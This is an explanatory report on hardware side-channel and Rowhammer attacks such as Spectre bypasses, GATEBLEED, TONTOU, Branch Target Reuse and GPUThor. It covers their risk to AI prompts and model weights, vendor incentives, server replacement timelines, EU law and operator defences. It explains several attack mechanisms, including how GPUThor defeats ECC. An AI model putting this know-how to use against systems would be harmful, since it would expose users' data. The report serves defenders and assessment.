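| March 2018 | Intel finishes its first patches for recent processors and announces redesigned chips |
| August 2018 | Intel launches the first laptop processors with a hardware fix for Meltdown |
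| April 2019 | Cascade Lake, the first Xeon generation with hardware fixes, goes on general sale |
| Late 2021 to early 2022 | Half of the affected servers have been replaced, if owners kept them for five or six years (estimate) |

Patches came first, but they depended on other companies and on users. In *Security First Pledge*, an open letter of 11 January 2018, Intel's then chief executive, Krzanich, called it critical that system manufacturers and consumers adopt them promptly. In March he told Fortune (2018) that Intel had completed the patches for processors up to five years old.

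Krzanich announced the redesign in the same month. In a statement quoted by TechPowerUp (2018), he described the change as "partitioning", which puts additional barriers between applications and between privilege levels. The redesign addressed Meltdown and the version of Spectre that exploits indirect branches. Intel relied on software to address the other main version of Spectre, in which a program reads past the end of a list.

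Intel had the advantage of knowing about the flaws for months before they became public, and Cascade Lake was a revision of an existing server design that was already due in 2018. An Intel engineer told Fortune that the new circuits also removed much of the slowdown caused by the software patches. That gave customers a reason to want the new chips even if they weren't worried about attacks.

Even so, the server chip was late. Intel had expected it in the fourth quarter of 2018, but only a few large customers had received it by then.

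Buyers of personal computers also had trouble telling which chips had the fix. Intel promised the fix for "8th generation" Core processors, but had been selling processors under that name since 2017. AnandTech asked how customers would identify the repaired chips, but didn't have a complete answer when it published *Intel Publishes Spectre & Meltdown Hardware Plans*. The two versions of the Core i9-9900K later caused the same problem because they shared a model name.

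### Two new generations before GATEBLEED became public

The researchers first reported GATEBLEED to Intel four months after AMX went on sale. Intel launched two more chip generations with AMX before the researchers presented the attack.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Intel launches the fourth-generation Xeon, its first with AMX |
| May 2023 | The researchers begin reporting the leak to Intel |
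| December 2023 | Intel launches the fifth generation |
| May 2024 | The reporting period ends |
| June 2024 | Lenovo releases its partial firmware fix |
| September 2024 | Intel launches the first sixth-generation Xeons with AMX |
| October 2025 | The researchers present the attack at MICRO |

The factory times suggest that Intel had little chance to change the fifth generation. If its processors took 20 to 26 weeks to make, production for a December launch had to start in June or July 2023, only a month or two after the first report. By the same calculation, production of the sixth generation had to start between March and May 2024, which left Intel ten months to a year to investigate the leak, change the design and verify it. That might have been enough time for a small revision, but probably not for a new power-control circuit.

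Kalyanapu and colleagues don't name any chip in which Intel has changed the power gating. Intel never documented the original wake-up delays, so a buyer can't rely on a manual to learn whether a newer chip has them. Running the researchers' test code on the chip would be a better check.

Intel has not announced a redesign, and lack of information is unlikely to be the reason. The company confirmed the findings, one of its researchers was a co-author, and Intel Labs helped fund the work. Intel may have judged the leak too minor to justify a redesign, or made a change without announcing it.

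The timeline makes Mirbagher Ajorpaz's warning about redesigns plausible, but a partial fix reached existing Lenovo servers 13 months after the first report.

### How long do companies keep their servers?

A redesigned chip protects a company only after the company replaces its old servers. The best public evidence on how long this takes comes from financial filings, where companies disclose the expected useful life over which they spread a server's cost.

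| Company | Expected life of servers |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years |
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years |

The Alphabet entry comes from the company's annual report for 2025, the Microsoft entry from its annual report (2026), and the Meta entry from a Hudson Labs summary of company disclosures.

These are accounting estimates, so a company may run a server for longer or retire it sooner. theCUBE Research reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all raised theirs from three or four years to six in the early 2020s. If the companies also kept their servers that much longer, vulnerable ones stayed in use for an extra two or three years.

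In 2024, Amazon lengthened the expected life of its servers from five years to six. At the start of 2025, it cut the expected life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI, according to its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. Meta, by contrast, extended the life of most of its servers in 2025.

AI accelerators may have shorter lives than ordinary servers. theCUBE Research expects the usual six years to shrink to about five because Nvidia is releasing new designs faster. Reuse lengthens their lives, since a GPU that is no longer good enough for training the largest models can still do other work. Fortune (2026) reports that large cloud companies spread the cost of GPUs and other hardware over five or six years, but that one critic, Brightman, doubts the equipment will last that long.

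Suppose a company keeps each server for *L* years, buys the same number every year, and buys only repaired chips from now on. After *t* years, the share of its servers that still have the flaw is:

share still exposed = 1 − *t* / *L*

The share falls to half after *L*/2 years. In a growing company it falls faster, because the new servers add to the fleet as well as replacing old ones. If the company retires nothing and its fleet grows by a fraction *g* each year, the share is:

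share still exposed = 1 / (1 + *g*)<sup>*t*</sup>

According to Alphabet's filing, the original cost of its technical infrastructure in service rose from $141.9 billion to $203.7 billion during 2025. Servers and network equipment made up about 60% of the total at the start and end of the year, so their cost grew roughly 44%, from about $85 billion to $122 billion.

| Assumption | Time until half the servers have the repaired chip |
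|---|---|
| Constant fleet, servers kept for 3 years | 1.5 years |
| Constant fleet, servers kept for 5 years | 2.5 years |
| Constant fleet, servers kept for 6 years | 3 years |
| Fleet grows 44% a year, nothing retired | 1.9 years |

The last row understates the problem. The vulnerable share falls because the company has more servers in total, but every vulnerable machine is still running. Alphabet's spending may also have grown faster than its number of servers if each server became more expensive. In practice, vendors sell old and new chips side by side, which lengthens all of these times.

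Companies can replace vulnerable servers sooner, but they lose the remaining value of the old ones. If a $10,000 server has an expected life of six years, retiring it after two means writing off about $6,700 and buying a replacement four years early. Retiring even part of a large fleet early can be expensive. Calcbench's *On Amazon and Server Lifespans* (2025) reports that Amazon recorded $920 million of extra depreciation in late 2024 after deciding to retire some equipment early, for reasons unrelated to a security flaw.

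Sometimes an owner can replace just the processor. Cascade Lake fits the same socket as the generation before it, and the fifth-generation Xeon can run in many servers built for the fourth. This is cheaper than buying a new server, but someone still has to open each machine, install the new processor and test it.

### Do the shortages of 2026 slow replacement?

Memory and advanced chip packaging have both been scarce in 2026, which probably adds to the delay. A redesigned processor needs memory to work, and most large AI accelerators need advanced packaging to connect their processors to memory chips.

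Rising component prices make a new server more expensive. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* reports that Microsoft named component prices as one reason for higher spending. Microsoft now expects to use its data center buildings for 25 years instead of 15, but that doesn't show how long it will keep its servers.

Microsoft now has more money tied up in obtaining parts. According to its annual report, other companies owed it $8.2 billion under arrangements for buying server components in June 2025 and $27.8 billion a year later.

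Strong demand also gives companies a reason to keep old servers. S&P Global (2026) reported in March that demand for AI capacity still exceeded supply at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. While that lasts, a company can earn more by adding a new server than by using it to replace one that still works.

Limited electricity could have the opposite effect. A data centre that can't get more power may retire old servers early because newer ones do more work per watt. None of the filings shows how many replacements the shortages have delayed.

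### Why vendors rarely compete on leakage

Customers can measure a processor's speed and power use, and vendors advertise both. Kalyanapu and colleagues cite Intel's claim of up to ten times the AI performance of the previous generation and three times the performance per watt with AMX. Buyers have no similar figure for how much information a chip leaks.

This makes a fix for GATEBLEED hard to justify commercially. If Intel kept AMX powered all the time, reviewers would notice the extra power use, but ordinary benchmarks wouldn't show any benefit. Asher says in NC State's announcement that companies use power gating "to gain a competitive advantage", and a company that gave it up alone would lose some of that advantage.

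Intel had to act quickly on the disk fault in 2011 because customers would have noticed their drives failing. The incentives are very different for a leak, which doesn't stop a computer from working and often exposes the data of someone other than the customer who bought the chip.

Vendors do compete on some kinds of security. On its *Security Starts with Intel* page, Intel advertises that AMD had 3.5 times as many vulnerabilities as Intel in the components that check a computer's software at startup. But counting published vulnerabilities can discourage vendors from looking for them. Such counts also leave out leaks that the vendor doesn't classify as vulnerabilities, such as those from the physical attacks on memory encryption for which Intel said it wouldn't issue a CVE.

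### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, could change some of these incentives. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including processors. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours, send more detail within 72, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A leak that researchers have shown only in a laboratory doesn't trigger these deadlines.

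The main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, fix new ones without delay and have a policy for handling reports from researchers. They must generally provide security updates for free. Support must last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. It must last longer for products with a longer expected use, so a chip that customers normally keep for six years should get about six years of support.

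The act sets no deadline for redesigning a chip, and a microcode or firmware update may be enough to comply. Under the act, a vulnerability counts as exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. A vendor could argue that a side-channel vulnerability doesn't qualify if the attacker has to run a program on the same core as the victim.

Chips sold before the main duties start are mostly exempt from them, though not from the reporting rules. But the exemption covers individual chips, not whole product lines. If a vendor still supplies an older design to the EU market after December 2027, the newly sold chips must comply, so the vendor has a reason to fix that design as well as the next one.

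## Do the fixes hold once they ship?

Researchers often find a way around a fix after it ships, so vendors of leaky hardware may need all the years of security updates that the Cyber Resilience Act requires. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly bypassed the defences against Spectre variant 2, the version of Spectre that exploits indirect branches. Nvidia's main defence against Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts memory, lasted about a year. Most of these fixes still made attacks harder, and new chips have eliminated a few flaws.

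### How eIBRS protects the kernel

When a processor reaches an indirect branch, it predicts the destination from a table of past branch destinations. The same branch can have several destinations, so the processor picks an entry using the branch history, a condensed record of the path that led to the branch.

Programs on the same core share this hardware. In the original attack, an ordinary program filled the table with misleading entries and then called the kernel, the central part of the operating system, which can read the whole machine's memory. A branch in the kernel used one of the attacker's entries, so the processor briefly ran code that leaked a secret.

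Intel's newer processors prevent this with Enhanced IBRS (eIBRS), which keeps the kernel's entries separate from those of ordinary programs. The kernel had to switch on the original IBRS each time it took over from a program, while eIBRS works automatically. AMD and Arm have similar features. Because eIBRS is built into the chip, its record is a good test of whether redesigning a chip stops a leak.

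### Bypasses from 2022 to 2025

Branch History Injection (BHI), which researchers published in 2022, worked because eIBRS separated the table entries but not the history. The attacker's program runs a chosen sequence of branches just before it calls the kernel. The resulting history makes the processor pick a kernel entry that belongs to a different branch. The researchers read arbitrary kernel memory on Intel processors, although Vumetric quotes them as saying that eIBRS did stop attackers from planting their own entries. Arm's *Spectre-BHB* describes the same problem in Arm processors.

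At first, the attack seemed to need eBPF, a feature that lets users run small programs inside the kernel, so turning eBPF off for ordinary users looked like enough protection. Researchers later carried out the attack without it, and Intel extended its advice in April 2024. Older Intel chips now run a short loop that overwrites the branch history whenever a program enters the kernel. Newer chips can isolate that history in hardware.

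Two more attacks followed in May 2025. *Training Solo*, from the VUSec security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, showed that an attacker can make the kernel itself train the predictor to guess wrong. Separating the kernel from other programs doesn't help, because both the training and the wrong prediction happen inside the kernel. The researchers demonstrated the attack by reading a Linux password file. Intel responded with a new instruction that stops earlier history from influencing later predictions.

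The other attack, Branch Privilege Injection, broke the central guarantee of eIBRS. Intel's processors update the predictor slightly late, and an attacker can use the delay to get their own entry labelled as the kernel's. The attack leaks 5.6 KiB of kernel memory per second (Semiconductor Engineering, 2025). The researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, said Intel's defences had worked for nearly six years. That count leaves out BHI, which got around eIBRS without breaking it.

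Cloud servers needed another fix for VMScape, an attack from a customer's virtual machine on the host software that manages it. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* says Linux developers were adding software defences that differ between processor families.

### The gap between cleaning a predictor and using it

Many of these defences clean or isolate the predictor and then rely on it staying safe until the kernel uses it. Trujillo and Yan showed in *TONTOU* (August 2026) that an attacker can interfere during that gap, even if it lasts only a few instructions.

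The attack uses interrupts, which make a processor pause its current work and run other kernel code. An ordinary program can set a timer so that an interrupt arrives while the kernel is in the gap. The interrupt code contains its own branches, which can put misleading predictions back. To make the gap easier to hit, the attacker pushes the next instructions out of the cache, so the processor has to wait for them.

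On an AMD Zen 2 processor with all default Linux defences on, the researchers read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 92% accuracy. They found the file with the system's password hashes in five of ten attempts, which took 18 minutes. On recent Intel processors, they caused wrong predictions in the kernel but did not demonstrate a complete data theft.

AMD told the researchers that it planned a kernel patch. Intel paid them a bounty but does not consider a fix necessary, because exploiting the flaw in practice "depends on many factors". Arm said it does not actively protect against this category of leakage.

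This was the latest in a long series of repairs for AMD. The company first recommended a light version of retpoline, then switched to the standard version when researchers showed the light one was insufficient. Retbleed defeated the standard version in 2022. An attack called Inception defeated the replacement, and Trujillo and Yan have now bypassed the defence against Inception.

### Old predictions for new code

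A just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates a program into machine code while the program runs. Web browsers use one for JavaScript, and the Linux kernel uses one for small filter programs. When the compiler deletes old code and puts new code in the same memory, the processor may keep a prediction that points to the old code.

VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) describes how to exploit this. The attacker loads a filter program, runs it to train the predictor, then replaces it with a second one. The processor follows the outdated prediction and jumps into the middle of an instruction in the new code. It then reads the bytes from that point as different instructions, which the attacker has designed to leak data.

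The researchers read 8 bytes per second on modern Intel processors. That rate was enough to get the administrator's password hash in three to five minutes on a default installation of Ubuntu 24.04, according to OpenNET's *BTR* (2026). The flaw also affects AMD and Arm processors. VUSec estimated a leak of tens of bytes per second in Firefox but did not build a complete exploit. The attack did not work in GraalVM, Oracle's system for running several programming languages, because other activity cleared the predictions too quickly.

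The hardware vendors said software should use an existing command, the indirect branch predictor barrier (IBPB), to clear old predictions. Linux developers added a fix that does this on every core when the kernel reuses the memory. OpenNET dates the fix to early July, almost three months before the researchers published the attack. Oracle now randomises where GraalVM puts its code, and Mozilla is relying on a broader effort to run websites in separate processes.

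grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* explains that some predictions survived the barrier on Intel processors until a microcode update. It also reports that almost no ordinary programs use the barrier to protect themselves from each other. Google Chrome was the only exception its author had seen.

| Attack | Where researchers demonstrated it | What they read | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
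| Branch History Injection, 2022 | Intel, with Arm also affected | Kernel memory | Software, then history isolation in newer chips |
| Training Solo, 2025 | Intel | Kernel memory, including a password file | Software and a new instruction |
| Branch Privilege Injection, 2025 | Six generations of Intel chips | Kernel memory at 5.6 KiB per second | Microcode |
| TONTOU, August 2026 | AMD Zen 2 | Kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second | Kernel patch planned by AMD, none by Intel |
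| Branch Target Reuse, September 2026 | Intel, with AMD and Arm also affected | Kernel memory at 8 bytes per second | Linux update |

The demonstrations targeted passwords, but an attacker who can read kernel memory can usually reach other programs' data. At 8 bytes per second, reading a 2,000-character prompt would take about four minutes once the attacker had found it. Copying the weights of a small 16 GB model would take more than 60 years. At the speed of Branch Privilege Injection, the prompt would take about a third of a second and the weights about a month. Errors matter less for text than for keys, because a prompt with 8% of its characters wrong is still readable.

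### How Rowhammer can give an attacker control

Rowhammer differs from the other attacks here because the attacker changes data instead of measuring a by-product. It threatens privacy because a changed bit can give the attacker control of the machine, and with it access to every secret in memory.

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip regularly refreshes each row, every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory that many GPUs use. Reading a row activates it, which also disturbs the rows beside it. If a program reads one row often enough between refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips, even if the program has no access to that row. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) found that 12,300 to 15,800 activations were enough to flip bits on the GPUs attacked.

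Modern memory detects rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers get around this by also reading many decoy rows, so the detector misses the rows used in the attack.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such flips on an Nvidia GPU, the RTX A6000, and used them to damage AI models. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* reports that flipping a single bit in a weight could cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. In the half-precision format, for example, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655.

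Three attacks in 2026 went further by corrupting the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory. The attacker arranges for one of their own table entries to contain a vulnerable bit. When the bit flips, the entry points to another page table, which the attacker can edit. By editing it, they can give themselves access to any memory on the GPU, and often to the CPU's memory.

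### What error correction costs, and how GPUThor defeated it

After GPUHammer, Nvidia advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC) memory. In a July 2025 notice quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), Nvidia said that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". With ECC on, the A6000 stores an extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it correct one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. The extra bytes take up about 3 GB for 48 GB of data, and ECC slows machine learning by up to 10%.

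This was good advice at the time, because GPUHammer caused only 16 flips per gigabyte and two were very unlikely to fall in the same block. A gigabyte contains about 67 million blocks. If *n* flips are spread at random, then:

blocks with two flips per GB ≈ *n*² / (2 × 67,000,000)

For 16 flips, the result is about two in a million. But it grows with the square of the number of flips, so an attack that causes many more can defeat ECC quite suddenly.

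GPUThor caused about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000 and 378,000 on the more vulnerable RTX A5000. Earlier attacks activated decoy rows as often as the rows that caused flips. Lin and colleagues learned how the GPU merges repeated reads and that its Rowhammer defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, which let them activate the rows that caused flips more often than the decoys. The formula predicts about 49 blocks with two flips in the half gigabyte they tested on the A6000, and they found 53 with ECC off.

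They then turned ECC on and attacked four sections of the A6000's memory for about a day each. ECC detected 94 errors that it couldn't correct. Each one stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it, so an attacker could crash the GPU about once an hour.

Lin and colleagues also took control of the host computer in two ways:

- **Three flips in one block.** ECC mistook this for a single error and "corrected" a fourth bit, so the programs kept running with corrupted data. The researchers found one such case.
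- **Two flips in one block.** ECC detected the error, but the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop the attacker's program, which needed less than one. This worked only with the IOMMU off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of the CPU's memory a GPU can reach.

Finding suitable bits without crashing the GPU took four days, and the final step took under two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says the takeover works on all four cards in the study with ECC enabled. The researchers demonstrated this only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three didn't let them enable ECC.

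Nvidia still recommends ECC. CyberInsider reports that Nvidia also advises customers to turn on IOMMU isolation, watch for memory errors and reconsider which users share a GPU.

### Which data-centre GPUs are affected?

GPUThor caused no bit flips on four of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs: the A10, L4, L40 and A30. The first three use GDDR6, and the A30 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory in most large AI accelerators. Lin and colleagues searched only 1 GB on each and say that these GPUs may have a different defence or may not be vulnerable.

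A GPU that resists one attack pattern may be vulnerable to another. GPUThor found no bit flips on any card from Nvidia's Ada generation, but TechSpot reports that researchers at UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech developed another GDDR6 attack that threatens systems with Ada GPUs as well as older Ampere ones.

Lin and colleagues don't list the A100, which companies have used to train many large models, among the GPUs they tested. They argue that its ECC would also mishandle three flips in one block, but nobody has shown that an attacker can cause those flips on an A100. The A30, from the same chip family, had no flips, and Nvidia says that tests of the same patterns on HBM2e, the memory in some A100s, found none either. Newer accelerators use later types of HBM with additional error correction inside the memory chips, and Lin and colleagues leave attacks on them to future research.

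### Do repeated bypasses mean that the fixes fail?

The case for pessimism is that defences keep relying on assumptions that later prove wrong. eIBRS separated branch predictions but left the branch history shared, and later defences assumed that a clean predictor would stay clean. ECC's weakness was easier to foresee, because researchers had already defeated it in CPU memory and the GPUHammer team warned in 2025 that an attack with more bit flips might overwhelm it on GPUs.

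But a fix that researchers eventually bypass can still protect users. Without ECC, GPUThor takes control of a machine with an A6000 in 1.1 minutes. With ECC, the preparation alone takes four days, and a mistake can crash the GPU and alert the operator. Kaspersky's *GPUThor* (2026) says the attack can bypass ECC "in theory". That wording is too weak for an attack that has been demonstrated, but it fairly reflects how much effort the attack takes.

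The Spectre record is less clear. The two attacks from 2026 are about a thousand times slower than Branch Privilege Injection, but that attack came three years after the much-publicised BHI and broke a more basic protection. The speeds were measured on different chips, so they don't show a steady decline. All five attacks still require the attacker to run code on the victim's machine, and vendors could respond with software or microcode. Spectre fixes have mostly been quick to deploy but have needed regular repair.

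New chips have permanently fixed some other flaws, including Meltdown and MDS. Meltdown was easier to fix than Spectre because the processor was passing on data it should have blocked, and designers could stop this without giving up prediction. Spectre exploits prediction itself, which only works if the processor keeps a record of what ran before.

Hardware changes may also be able to end Rowhammer. Newer memory designs can count how often a program activates each row and refresh the neighbours before any bits flip, which makes decoys much less useful to an attacker. According to Lin and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much such defences would slow a GPU or how much space they would need. Owners can't add them to the memory on existing cards.

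## How large is the risk today, and what can operators do before new chips arrive?

No data theft through a hardware side channel has been confirmed outside laboratories and authorised tests. Most organisations that run AI models are more likely to leak users' prompts through mistakes in the serving software. Cloud providers face a higher risk from side channels because they rent parts of the same machine to unrelated customers. Operators can already prevent many side-channel leaks by changing who shares the hardware.

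### Has anyone used these attacks?

Intel said in 2025 that it knew of no real-world exploits of transient execution vulnerabilities. The Hacker News reported that Cloudflare, which runs small programs for many customers on shared servers, found no signs of a Spectre attack on that service in the last three years. No criminal or government is known to have used GATEBLEED or the other attacks on AI models.

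MITRE's *TID-103*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, states that antivirus vendors have observed Spectre and, to a lesser extent, Meltdown "in the wild", but it names no victim, attacker or stolen data. Antivirus software can flag a file because it contains researchers' published code, so a sighting shows that attack code is circulating but doesn't show that anyone has used it to steal data.

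The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence of safety, because these attacks leave few traces. Research detectors missed GATEBLEED, for example, most of the time.

### Why the risk could be large

Every software protection depends on the chip underneath. Forough and colleagues point out that an adversary with enough privilege below the software can bypass its defences. Operators can still stop GATEBLEED by keeping strangers' code off the core that runs the model. Its researchers therefore overstate the danger when they warn, as ITPro's *Researchers sound alarm over AI hardware vulnerabilities that expose training data* reports, that hardware attacks can get around all encryption, sandboxing and privilege controls.

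The argument is more convincing for public clouds. Researchers quoted by SC Media doubt that processor flaws threaten regular users much. But they say cloud companies are different because they "provide remote code execution as a service", meaning that anyone with a credit card can run a program on their machines.

In 2025, VUSec combined two flaws that researchers had known about since 2018. One, L1TF, lets a virtual machine on an older Intel processor read whatever is in its core's L1 cache. The other is a partial Spectre weakness in the host's software, which the attacker uses to make the host load chosen data into that cache. Developers had left many such weaknesses in place because they seemed harmless on their own. In an attack on Google Cloud that took hours, the researchers found out which other customers were on the machine and what programs they were running, then extracted a web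 server's encryption key.

On Amazon's AWS cloud, the same attack exposed only non-sensitive data belonging to the host. In *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, Saidi says that customers' data was not at risk on Nitro, AWS's current system. This is probably because Nitro's hypervisor keeps customers' memory out of its own address space, so the host cannot load it by mistake. Google applied new fixes.

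Cloudflare (2026) describes a Spectre attack in its own production environment that stole a login token from another program on the same server, leaking 12 bits per second with 99% accuracy. The researchers controlled both programs and had planted the token themselves (Jungco, 2026, *Remote Spectre Attack Leaks Cloudflare Worker JWT*). An earlier attack that Cloudflare developed leaked only 120 bits per hour. Stealing a 2,000-character prompt would take five and a half days at that rate, compared with 22 minutes at the new one. Cloudflare has since strengthened its defences.

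### Why the risk could be small

Each attack on AI models has requirements that are hard to meet on someone else's server:

- GATEBLEED needs time on the victim's core, and the cache attack on detokenization needs to run there at the same moment as the victim.
- MoEcho needs a shared core or GPU, and PolicySniff needs a GPU with no other customer's work on it.
- TranScope needs permission to read performance counters.
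- TDXRay needs control of the host, and TEE.fail needs physical access as well.
- FeatureBleed needs only the timing of replies, but the differences are small enough for network delays to hide.

The attacker usually also has to know which model and software the victim uses, and often has to practise on an identical copy. VUSec lists similar reasons to doubt that transient execution attacks are practical: they take expert knowledge, leak data slowly and unreliably, and work only on a shared processor. A skilled team can overcome all these obstacles, as VUSec did in its own attack on Google Cloud. But that attack targeted an encryption key, which is short and valuable, and a prompt is rarely worth as much effort.

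### Easier ways to lose the same data

Attackers also have much simpler options. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, published in September 2026, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama examined software that people use to run language models on their own computers. They put a unique random code in each prompt, sent prompts from 12 users in turn to one llama.cpp server, and then searched the server's memory. They found 110 readable copies of prompts, from 11 of the 12 users.

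The server's ordinary code copies a prompt several times while unpacking the request and adding the model's formatting. When the server no longer needs a copy, it marks the memory as free but doesn't overwrite it. Running part of the model on a GPU doesn't prevent the copying, because the CPU still prepares the prompt.

An attacker must be able to read the server process's memory to exploit this. Ubuntu's default settings stop most programs from reading each other's memory, even under the same user account, so the risk comes mainly from malware that has extra privileges or uses a second flaw that exposes memory.

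Ibrahim and colleagues also found leaks that need no access to the machine. If an operator turns on llama.cpp's option to save conversations, any user with a valid key can load another user's saved conversation, because the server doesn't check whom it belongs to. This worked in all 200 trials, and in 126 of them the model then repeated the victim's secret.

The other leak comes from prompt caching, in which the server keeps its intermediate results for text it has processed and reuses them when a new prompt starts the same way. An attacker can guess how someone's prompt began, send the same words, and see whether the answer starts quickly. Across four models, the first token took 20 to 318 milliseconds with a cached beginning and 786 to 2,998 milliseconds without one. The smallest gap for any model was 766 milliseconds, more than 70,000 times AMX's longest wake-up delay. The test worked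 perfectly over a real internet connection, although the attacker has to guess the words correctly.

Hypervisor bugs can expose far more data than Spectre attacks. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers read 127 GB of a DigitalOcean server's memory from inside a virtual machine. Branch Privilege Injection, the fastest of the recent Spectre attacks, would take about eight months to read that much.

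Software mistakes have also exposed real users' data. In 2023, a caching bug in ChatGPT let some people see the titles and histories of other users' chats, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. Operators should therefore fix the software first, especially since those repairs rarely slow the system down.

### Do cloud customers share cores and GPUs?

AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes how most virtual machines on AWS get their own processor cores for as long as they run. They never share the L1 cache with another customer, and they share the L2 cache only on A1, an older type. This blocks GATEBLEED and the detokenization attack between customers. Smaller machines may still share the L3 cache, which is enough for attacks such as Cache Telepathy.

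The exception is AWS's cheaper "burstable" machines, where customers can take turns on a core. AWS says it clears the previous customer's state at every switch. GATEBLEED is unlikely to work there anyway, because the burstable types that AWS names (T3, T3a and T4g) all went on sale before Intel launched AMX.

Microsoft uses a scheduler that keeps virtual machines from sharing a core's private buffers. Microsoft also removes sensitive data from the hypervisor's memory. Microsoft (2018) reported that these measures had a "relatively negligible performance impact" in Azure. GATEBLEED only requires virtual machines to take turns on a core, which this kind of scheduler doesn't by itself prevent.

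Separate cores also don't protect one program from another inside a customer's own virtual machine. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) describes three flaws of this kind. Customers had to patch their operating systems, then stop and start their machines.

Large cloud companies usually rent out whole GPUs, but all three of the biggest also offer fractions of smaller ones.

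| Provider | Usual arrangement | Fractional GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Whole GPU on its G6 machines | As little as one-eighth of an Nvidia L4 |
| Google Cloud | Whole GPU for most workloads | Parts of an RTX PRO 6000, for virtual workstations |
| Microsoft Azure | Depends on the machine type | As little as one-sixth of an Nvidia A10 |

The AWS entries come from AWS's *Amazon EC2 G6 Instances*. AWS's fractional machines, which went on sale in July 2025, were its first with partitioned GPUs, according to its *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs* (2025). The other entries come from Google Cloud's *About GPU instances* and Microsoft's *Choose the right size for your workload with NVads A10 v5*.

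Researchers demonstrated the leaks between GPU partitions on the H100 and GH200, which Google doesn't divide among customers this way. The leaks matter more to companies and universities that split a large GPU among their own staff, and to smaller providers, which may have different rules. The Rowhammer attack GPUThor caused no errors on the A10 or L4.

Chatbot users' requests usually pass through the same serving software and GPU as everyone else's, often in the same batch. But unlike customers who rent machines, people who use a chatbot over the internet can't run their own code on the server, so they can only time its replies or exploit its bugs.

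### Keeping other people off the hardware

Separation is the most effective measure because it removes the access an attacker needs to observe the victim, including through attacks that nobody has discovered yet. Some options provide more separation than others.

Dedicated cores stop attacks that need access to the victim's L1 cache or AMX unit. They leave the L3 cache and main memory shared, and they don't stop an attack like VUSec's, in which the host fetches another customer's data. A dedicated server, which AWS offers, removes other customers, but the provider's staff, network attackers and the customer's own programs remain possible threats.

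Giving each tenant a whole GPU stops both time-slicing attacks, such as PolicySniff, and leaks between partitions. GPUs in the same server can still affect each other through main memory.

The cost is mostly unused capacity. A customer that rents a whole L4 GPU for a model that fits on one-eighth of it pays for eight times as much hardware as it needs, while a customer that already fills a server loses almost nothing.

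Organisations with their own servers must set this up themselves. In its guidance on the 2019 MDS leaks, Broadcom says that VMware's standard updates protect virtual machines that take turns on a core. To protect virtual machines that run on a core at the same time, the owner must turn on a special scheduler, which may slow the server noticeably. For GPUs, Thomas (2025) writes that Windows Server can give a virtual machine either a whole GPU or an isolated fraction of one.

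Anyone who runs untrusted code beside a model in the same virtual machine can also turn off simultaneous multithreading, which Microsoft's *Guidance for mitigating silicon based micro-architectural and speculative execution side-channel vulnerabilities* lists as an option. Turning it off blocks the detokenization attack but not GATEBLEED.

### Turning off AMX

A customer can disable AMX in a model's software without help from Intel or the cloud provider. The model then leaves no trace in the AMX unit for GATEBLEED to measure. The older AVX-512 unit also has a wake-up delay, but it is far shorter. Disabling AMX does not stop FeatureBleed or TranScope, because researchers demonstrated both without it.

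Turning AMX off could severely slow a model that runs on the CPU and relies on AMX for speed, so it makes most sense where the model runs on a GPU and the CPU does little arithmetic.

### Clearing memory between users

Clearing memory stops one user from reading what another left behind, as in LeftoverLocals. It does nothing about timing while both are active.

Wiping memory adds little delay, but it's hard to clear every copy of a prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues found that response time changed by less than 0.6% when llama.cpp wiped its stored intermediate results. They also cleared some of the other places that hold prompts. This reduced the number of readable copies from 110 to 78 and the amount of readable text by 69%, but they could still recover prompts from 11 of the 12 users.

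Restarting the server program is more thorough. After a restart, the researchers found no prompts in the memory the program had used, though they didn't check whether the physical memory still held them. Reloading a 9 GB model from a disk that reads 3 GB per second takes about three seconds, a delay that is acceptable between departments or shifts but not between requests.

Operators should also check their logs for saved prompts. LM Studio, a popular program for running models locally, saved prompts to an unencrypted log file in the version that Ibrahim and colleagues tested. Changing one setting stopped this.

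### Limiting clocks and counters

Cloudflare goes further than most providers in hiding the time. According to Cloudflare's *Security model*, the clock a customer's program can read stays frozen while the program runs. But a program can send messages to another computer and use that computer's clock, and both Spectre attacks on the service did this. Cloudflare then added stronger barriers between customers' programs. A provider that rents out whole virtual machines can't freeze the clock.

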